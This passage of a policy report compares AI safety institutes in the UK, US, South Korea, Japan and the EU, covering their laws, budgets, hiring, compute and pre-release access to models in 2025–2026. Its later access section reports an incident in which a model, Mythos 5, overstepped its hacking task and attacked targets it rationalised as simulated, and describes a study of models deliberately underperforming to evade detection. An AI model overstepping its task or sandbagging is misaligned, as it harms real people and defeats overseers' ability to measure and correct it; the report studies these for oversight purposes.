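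Obernolte was also working on a much larger package with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft Great American AI Act, published two days after a White House order on AI in early June, would give the centre $100 million a year and replace many state AI laws with federal rules. FedScoop reported that the centre's guidelines would still be voluntary. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the two representatives introduced the part on overseeing frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

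None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control following the November midterms.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea has written its institute into law, as the American bills propose to do. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, provides that the science minister "may operate" an AI safety research institute, so a minister could lawfully decide not to have one. The act lists the institute's tasks, including analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and standards, cooperating with other countries and supporting companies' safety measures. The institute had already opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded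 laboratory.

The minister, not the institute, has the powers over companies. Operators of AI systems above a computing threshold, which a decree set at 10²⁶ operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the ministry. If the minister suspects a breach, officials can demand documents, inspect the company and order it to stop or correct what it is doing. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial amount for a large developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. An order could still embarrass a company, but the institute can only advise the minister to issue one.

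Japan's AI law has even less to do with its institute. Parliament passed the act in May 2025 to promote research and use of AI, and it took full effect that September. It does not mention the institute, which opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency that supports the software industry. The act creates an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister. It also directs the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give businesses "guidance, advice" and information in response. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy but face no penalty if they don't. This may work better than the lack of penalties suggests, because Japanese ministries have long relied on informal guidance that firms usually follow. It is less clear how much influence such guidance would have on foreign developers, such as those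 in San Francisco.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has powers that no national institute has. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the Office inside one of its own departments in early 2024, and uses it to exercise the Commission's powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Officials can demand documents and other information from a developer. They can evaluate a model themselves or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. They can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

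Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models. It also gave the Office a larger role in supervising AI products that a company builds on its own model.

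A developer can release a model in Europe without the Office's approval. Officials can order an evaluation only if the information they already have is not enough to judge compliance, or if they are investigating systemic risks. The act associates these large-scale dangers mainly with models trained using more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers' duties under the act depend on a company putting a model on the European market, so they are poorly suited to dangers from an agent that a developer uses only internally.

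Officials also have to hear about a problem before they can investigate it. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI, describes gaps in that duty. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason. If the duty is read narrowly, the Office would learn of too few incidents to make full use of its strong investigative powers.

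### Two American interventions in June 2026

The strongest action any government took against a frontier model in the first half of 2026 was taken under a trade law. On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company would need a licence before it exported or transferred them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline the same day, as reported in the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The letter did not restrict American users, but they lost access too, presumably because the company had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

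The government did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such "is-informed" letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned particular buyers, but the letter to Anthropic covered nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it.

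It is legally unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Fable's users receive answers, but the weights stay on the company's computers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as expanding laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it. If the Commerce Department's reading is right, it can in effect recall any American model that runs as an online service. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls ended on 30 June. They had lasted eighteen days, which was hardly long enough for a court to settle the question.

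The government's reasons are also hard to assess. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to get past the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and shared by other companies' models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls after the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, evaluated the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

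While those controls were still in force, the White House got a similar result from OpenAI by asking. Its offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that OpenAI sought approval by sending the government a list of customers and getting feedback on it. The company's executives said they could not explain how officials made their choices.

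OpenAI had no evident legal duty to agree. Only weeks earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary process for sharing models before release and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. That process did not yet exist. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the letter. The company may also have agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, since a company that expects to need the government's goodwill can give way without being threatened.

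Officials could make these interventions quickly, without waiting for Congress. But they had no published safety standard, gave companies no clear test to pass and explained little afterwards. Just Security argues that the department may be left with one-off private directives like these unless the government considers broader safety rules. An institute with legal duties could at least have given officials a public method for deciding which models were too dangerous to release.

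### Proposals for mandatory testing

Both companies were also proposing laws that month. OpenAI's plan would have required developers to give the US centre, then called CAISI, a chance to evaluate models before release. The centre could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have released its model if the centre missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of such a requirement would depend on the centre's capacity to keep up with every new model. Under OpenAI's plan, a Congress that disliked the rule could make it ineffective by leaving the centre short of staff.

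In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that testing should be mandatory for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, and only to developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Quartz (2026) reported that these developers would have to publish summaries of their tests and have at least one independent evaluator review the findings, and that the government could block or delay a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk.

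On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for more in a letter to Senate leaders. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards, and independent audits to be compulsory. The day before, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that consensus was elusive and Trump still opposed regulation. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that in October Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a sponsor of February's voluntary bill, published principles that included a federal role in testing.

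*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that goes beyond testing finished models. The outline, published on 30 November, has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of frontier development. Under this outline, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The last two parts respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

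Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models, and that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps give Amodei's proposal some credibility, but they also expose it to the charge that a leading developer is designing rules to suit itself. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden it less than a competitor starting from nothing. The financial thresholds in its June framework would protect small companies, but not a rival about to exceed them. This is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, though it doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

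Three bills before Congress in early December would give the government power to block dangerous models, each through a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Sponsors | Stage in early December 2026 | Who would test | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan; Obernolte co-led only the first version | Introduced in July, revised in November | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models |
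| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Newly introduced | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary could block release |

The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers would know less in advance about what might lead the government to block a model. The SAFE AI Act has such standards and would give the US centre itself the power to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and to require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That matters in California, where officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in November, according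 to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Supporters of mandatory testing disagree about whether the centre should hold such powers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to invest heavily in the centre's technical work and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. That would preserve the centre's reputation as a neutral source of methods. Using private verifiers, as two of the bills propose, would reduce the centre's workload, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States would have to build that industry from scratch. It thinks government testers could be faster, since they would have only about five frontier developers to cover.

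OpenAI objected to the June request because holding back a model also keeps it from the people who defend computer networks, and the same objection would apply to a permanent licensing system. Its strength depends on how long reviews take and whether defenders can get early access, and a statute could set rules for both. The more immediate weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without most of the testing system meant to inform that decision.

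## Budgets, pay and recruitment

The bills before Congress would give the US centre far more work than it can currently afford. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Both figures are government allocations, and the institutes' actual spending is much harder to establish.

### AISI's budget

The Taskforce's original £100 million was not only for safety work. In June 2026, AISI's *About* put the institute's own funding at £66 million per financial year. According to DSIT (2026), the science ministry's annual report, the ministry set aside £240 million for AISI from April 2026 to March 2030 in the four-year settlement that followed the 2025 spending review.

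That is £60 million a year, slightly less than £66 million even before inflation. It may not be a cut, because the £240 million comes from the ministry's research budget and the £66 million may include other costs. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI to fund testing, research and technical standards. If ministers spread that evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have about £100 million a year.

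These figures are all promises or allocations, and may differ from what AISI spent. The science ministry's annual report divides its £15.5 billion of spending in 2025–26 into broad budget lines such as "science and research", with no separate line for AISI. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits public spending for Parliament, found that the ministry spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, though this doesn't mean that AISI underspent.

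The staff figures are also incomplete. In May 2024 the government said AISI's London team had more than 30 technical staff. By the end of March 2026 the institute had over 100, not counting people who work on policy, operations and strategy.

Technical salaries probably make up less than half of the budget. If 100 researchers all earned £145,000, the top of AISI's usual pay scale, their salaries and pensions would cost about £16.5 million a year, a quarter of £66 million. The rest has to cover other staff, outside contractors, computing and whatever share of AISI's grants comes from its own budget.

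### The US centre's budget

Congress funds the US centre through NIST. For the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to September 2026), it instructed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10 million.

President Trump asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million for 2027 and add 34 posts, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gave the new total as $28 million. About $11 million of the increase was for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. NIST expected to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four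 without it.

The table shows the figures in the same document for all of NIST's AI work, including the centre's.

| Fiscal year | Appropriated | Committed | Posts | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51.0 million | $38.2 million | 81 | 67 |
| 2026 | $56.0 million | $70.0 million (planned) | 93 | 82 |
| 2027 (request) | $73.0 million | $73.0 million (planned) | 127 | 111 |

The administration wanted to expand the centre while shrinking its parent agency, NIST. The budget request would have cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that reduction would have come from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added, but funding for NIST's laboratories would also have fallen, from $844 million to $729 million.

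Presidential requests are a poor guide to what Congress will do. A year earlier, NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) had requested $831.9 million, and Congress appropriated more than twice as much. Roll Call reported that Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, told colleagues in June 2026 that he wanted to give the centre more than the $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill. But Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* noted that the government was running on a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December. Such laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's level, so the centre was probably still waiting for its increase.

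The centre's $10 million is closer to one-ninth than one-eighth of AISI's £66 million, which was worth about $89 million at October's exchange rate. The gap is much narrower if the American figure includes the other AI researchers at NIST, whose work the centre can draw on. But most of those researchers don't test frontier models, and AISI can also get help from elsewhere in government. The ratio is a fair measure of how much each country has set aside for a specialist testing body, but not of its government's total spending on AI safety.

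### How AISI pays and hires its researchers

British civil service pay is too low to attract many AI researchers, so AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to a fairly ordinary salary. Tech Nation's AISI job advertisement, *Cyber Security researcher*, gives the full pay scale.

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
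| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At Level 7 the allowance is larger than the base salary. Staff receive it as ordinary pay, but AISI's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base. A Level 7 researcher therefore gets about £19,900 a year towards a pension, roughly half of what the same rate would produce on the full £145,000. The jobs are outside the pay framework that the civil service uses for its other digital and data specialists. AISI can also pay above the scale for the right person, and it offered to consider more than £145,000 when it advertised for its research director.

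The pay scale has not kept up with inflation. An AI Safety Institute advertisement from 2024 offered £85,000 at the bottom of Level 4 and £135,000 at the top of Level 6. Those limits were the same in 2026, when AISI advertised for a research scientist at Levels 5 and 6. Individual researchers may have moved up a level, but a new recruit at the same level earned less in real terms than in 2024.

AISI has also used an exception to the normal hiring rules. By law, the civil service must select people on merit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which independently regulates recruitment, lets departments skip the full competition for some temporary appointments, for example when they need specialist skills urgently, and for secondments, where another employer lends staff. These appointments normally last no more than two years. AISI advertised the 2024 job publicly,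 but labelled the contract "Temporary (not fair and open)" and offered it as a loan or secondment for 12 to 24 months.

Secondments and short contracts suit a new organisation that needs staff quickly. A university can lend a professor who wouldn't resign a permanent post, and an engineer can try government for a year. But a researcher who leaves after two years takes away knowledge of how the tests work, and someone else has to maintain them. Secondments from industry can also create conflicts of interest.

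AISI's *Careers* describes a selection process closer to a technology company's than a ministry's. Technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and then have two to four interviews. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules.

Security vetting is harder to speed up. The standard clearance for secret material usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. AISI could hire a biologist from California within months and then be unable to show them classified material. AISI can give new arrivals work that doesn't need clearance, but that leaves fewer people for the most sensitive tests.

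Keeping senior people is difficult too. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was AISI's chief scientist in June 2026 and had left the post by November. One departure is little evidence of how well AISI retains the rest of its staff.

### What held back American hiring

President Trump froze most federal hiring on 20 January 2025, and the freeze lasted until October. In February, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 employees who were still on probation, the trial period for new government staff. It dismissed around 70 in March. The centre's staff were especially at risk because most had joined within the previous year or so. Even those who kept their jobs had reason to look elsewhere, and joining was a risk that an engineer with an offer from a developer had little need to take.

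NIST's figures for 2025 suggest that money was not the only constraint. It had $51.0 million for AI and committed $38.2 million, leaving a quarter for later. It had 81 AI posts but 67 full-time equivalents, a measure that adds up the time people worked. The figures don't show the centre separately, and Congress also settled that year's budget late. But if NIST couldn't fill the posts it had, a bigger budget alone would not have produced many more testers.

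By 2026 NIST was protecting AI from the wider cuts. Its main research account fell from 2,675 posts to 2,450, while AI gained 12. The 2027 request assumes that the 34 new posts will be empty for about a quarter of the first year, so they would provide only 25 full-time equivalents. Recruiting people with these skills may take longer than that, and the House bill's cap on specialist hires would make it harder.

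The American centre's planned salaries are close to AISI's, so low pay may not explain its small staff. NIST's request includes five jobs titled "AI Research Scientist", three at $143,913 and two at $169,279. AISI's 2026 advertisement for a research scientist offers £105,000 to £115,000 at Level 5 and £125,000 to £135,000 at Level 6. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. At that rate, AISI's ranges are about $141,000 to $154,000 and $168,000 to $181,000.

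| | Lower of the two grades | Higher of the two grades |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (planned) | $143,913 | $169,279 |
| AISI (advertised) | $141,000–$154,000 | $168,000–$181,000 |

Headline pay therefore doesn't explain why AISI has recruited so many more researchers. A larger budget, more flexible hiring and a steadier political position are better explanations. However, the grades in the pay comparison may not match exactly, and the table leaves out pensions. NIST also uses one standard salary per grade for planning, so its actual offers could differ.

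Equal pay does not make the two jobs equally attractive, because American technology companies pay much more than most British ones, so an American researcher gives up more income by joining the government. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs in San Francisco at $300,000 or more, excluding shares. AISI competes with some of the same companies in London, and partly makes up for its lower pay with early access to unreleased models, influence on government and freedom from product deadlines. The US centre could offer much of that, but it would have to convince applicants that the job will still exist in two years.

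### Computing power and the cost of testing agents

AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, including the AI Research Resource, a group of British supercomputers for research. One of them, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025. The government has committed £1 billion to increase the resource's capacity twentyfold. The £1.5 billion is the value of machines and programmes that AISI shares with other researchers, so it doesn't count as part of the institute's budget.

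The US centre has worked since 2024 with the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which own some of the world's largest supercomputers. Under NIST's 2027 budget request, the centre would buy relatively little hardware itself. Of the $16 million increase requested, about $1.8 million is for equipment, $3 million is for research contracts, and just under a third is for pay and benefits.

A supercomputer is most useful for models with published weights, because an institute can run them, retrain them and examine their internals on its own machines. An institute can't run a closed model itself unless the developer hands over the weights. Testers normally send their questions to the developer's servers instead, and somebody has to pay for this use unless the developer waives the charge.

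Testing an agent costs much more than testing a chatbot. A chatbot test may need one question and one answer, but an agent trying to break into a simulated network may take hundreds of steps, and the model usually has to process the whole history again at each step. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), the final record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 20 million tokens to produce it. Developers charge less for text that a model has already processed, but agent tests are still expensive.

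Testers also have to repeat each task, since an agent that fails once may succeed the next time. If a model can complete an attack in 5 per cent of attempts, testers need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. With 30 such tasks, they would need 1,770 runs for a single model. Each run may need its own set of virtual machines, so that one attempt doesn't affect the next.

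Building the tests takes expensive human labour. For a hacking test, specialists have to design a realistic network, check that an attack on it is possible and make sure the agent can't cheat or get out. After its incident in August 2026, AISI began monitoring such tests in real time, which added to the work. New models may easily solve even a good test within a few months, and then the specialists have to build a harder one.

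The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab gives an idea of how much heavy use of frontier models can cost. Ministers are putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million, about three times AISI's annual budget, in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab's needs will differ from AISI's because it will use models to detect biological threats. Even so, an institute paying full price for that much use would need a far larger budget than either government has provided.

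## How institutes get access to unreleased models

The models an institute most needs to test are unreleased, and developers don't sell models before release. AISI and the US centre have no legal power to demand access, so they have to ask the developer for it. If the developer agrees, the two usually sign an access agreement, a voluntary memorandum that lets the institute test the developer's models.

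### How an access agreement works

Staff at the institute and the developer work out the terms, and senior people on each side sign. The US centre makes its own agreements. In the UK, ministers have also signed broader ones. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a legally non-binding memorandum that covered data centres, public services and sharing technical information with AISI.

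In the US institute's first two memoranda, Anthropic and OpenAI promised it access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). The memoranda also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Memoranda like these are only a framework, and the two sides still have to arrange each test. Since only the developer knows what it is about to release, it largely decides which models count as major.

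The developer also sets the timetable. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI wrote that testers need enough time to evaluate a model rigorously, check their results and report back before release. That is hard when the final version is ready only shortly before launch, so AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are earlier versions similar to the public one. A few more weeks of training could give the released model an ability that the proxy lacked, and AISI acknowledged that nobody had worked out how similar a proxy has to be.

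The longest continuous access any outside tester had to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Both AISI and the US centre tested the model. Three weeks is fifteen working days, so if the developer needs five to fix a problem and check the fix, the institute has ten left. Many companies never disclose how long outside testers had, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, so it is hard to tell whether this is typical.

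A developer doesn't want competitors to learn what its next model can do or when it will come out. The institute doesn't want the developer to see all its test questions, because questions that end up in training data could let a later model score well from memory. Questions about weapons may also draw on classified knowledge. AISI has suggested "non-logging guarantees", in which the developer would promise not to record what testers type.

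The institute normally gives its findings to the developer first, and the company may summarise them in the technical document it publishes with the model. Institutes sometimes publish their findings too. AISI and its American counterpart released joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December, each two to four weeks after the model's launch. The public hears much less about models that stay inside a company. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

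NIST's announcements don't give an end date for any of its agreements. The two sides can renegotiate an agreement, as the US centre did with OpenAI and Anthropic. An agreement can also stop providing access without anyone cancelling it, if the developer doesn't offer its next model.

### What testers can learn from each kind of access

Two institutes can both say they tested a model before release but have learned very different things if one had only the product customers would use and the other had a version without safeguards.

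| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send requests as a customer would, with filters on | If a dangerous task succeeds, a user could probably do it too | If it fails, whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards blocked it |
| Reduced safeguards | Turn off filters, or use a version that developers haven't trained to refuse | If the task succeeds, the model has the ability | Whether better prompts or tools would bring out more, and how well the safeguards work |
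| Visible reasoning | Read the text a model writes as it works through a task | Whether it mentioned a plan, a mistake or a suspicion that it was in a test | Whether that text gives the real cause of its behaviour |
| Weights | Run the model independently, retrain it and study its internal workings | What someone who stole the weights could do with them | Whether more skilled retraining would bring out more |

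*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, groups testers' access to models into black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access lets them examine the model itself. The paper recommends that companies, testers and governments all use these terms.

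Testers learn most by comparing a model with and without its safeguards. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks without safeguards, and the version for customers completes 3. The safeguards are stopping most casual misuse. But if a skilled attacker can raise the 3 to 50 after a day's work, the safeguards offer little protection against that attacker. Testers who had only the customer version might spend their whole three weeks getting past the safeguards and never learn that the model can complete 60 tasks without them.

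Access to models with weakened or no safeguards is now fairly common. According to the Future of Life Institute, at least one of GPT-5's outside testers had the model with its filters off and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The institute recorded the highest level of access that any tester received, so this doesn't establish what each government got. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and the reasoning of the AI monitors that enforce its rules. NIST says developers "frequently" give the US centre models with reduced or no safeguards.

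Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off in the July 2026 hacking test that led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations. The model, Mythos 5, went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is strong evidence about the model's tendencies when it has internet access and a hacking task, but it is not an estimate of how often customers would see the same behavior with the safeguards on.

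The incident also shows the value and limits of visible reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations and read the model's reasoning. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Without the reasoning, the researchers would have had little idea how the model justified its actions, but if they had taken it at face value, they might have attributed the whole incident to an honest misunderstanding.

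Access to weights matters most when a model might hide what it can do. In an exercise that UK AISI published in December 2025, one team trained several models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on a model's answers failed when it convincingly imitated a weaker model. Retraining an underperforming model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance, but the same method sometimes improved models that had not been underperforming, which caused false alarms. An institute can't use this method on a closed model unless the developer provides the weights or retrains the model on the institute's behalf.

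Developers have a good reason to refuse to share model weights, since a spy could steal any extra copy. RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, on matching types of access to their security risks. The think tank concluded that security concerns should not hinder evaluations critical to safety, and favours shared secure arrangements for carrying them out. This seems right for the most serious risks, but an institute asking for weights would have to protect them at least as well as the company does.

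### From the 2023 promise to signed agreements

The companies' 2023 promise to give the UK early or priority access to their models was slow to take effect. AISI announced in February 2024 that pre-deployment testing had begun, but in April Politico reported that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

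The two accounts are compatible, since AISI could say that testing had begun once it had access to one company's models. The original promise was also vague, because "priority" access could mean access after release and ministers had set no deadline. Other evaluators were having trouble too. In an online discussion of the post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, said the group wanted to test models before release and hoped the US government would require companies to allow it. Another participant complained that companies had committed at the Seoul summit to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

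Access improved that summer. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June launch, and AISI shared its results with the US institute, MeriTalk reported. In late August, the US institute signed its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry.

| Date | Government side | Developer | Subject |
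|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, OpenAI | Major new models before and after release; joint research |
| February 2025 | UK government | Anthropic | AI in public services; work with AISI |
| July 2025 | UK government | OpenAI | Infrastructure and public services; sharing technical information with AISI |
| December 2025 | AISI | Google DeepMind | Safety and security research |
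| May 2026 | US centre (CAISI) | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Evaluations before and after release; research |
| May 2026 | AISI | Microsoft | Evaluating dangerous capabilities; testing safeguards; resilience research |

The British agreements vary more than the American ones. Google DeepMind's December 2025 memorandum is about research, and the company said it would share models, data and ideas with AISI and publish jointly with it. That is valuable, but agreeing to do joint research does not commit the company to providing its next model before launch. AISI's testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards was also voluntary, as the institute stressed in September 2025.

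On 5 May 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings and can be changed quickly as AI advances. NIST said that the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST did not explain how the renegotiated terms differed from those of 2024.

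The threat of a mandate may have helped. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering a system for clearing new models before release.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

In June, US export controls on Anthropic's models showed how easily Washington could cut off AISI's access. The controls shut out foreign governments too, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend asking for a British exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In July, after the controls had ended, AISI was testing Mythos 5.

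On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, and AISI did not get it. Drawing on a Financial Times report, Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not previously left AISI out of its pre-release testing, and that similar American organisations had received the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

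The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

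A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That is reasonable for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because defenders need time to fix them. It is less clear why giving access to testers in a close ally's government would add much to the danger. The official also said the US had followed this policy with "every new frontier model", because the companies were American. If so, the policy had not previously stopped Anthropic from including AISI in its pre-release testing.

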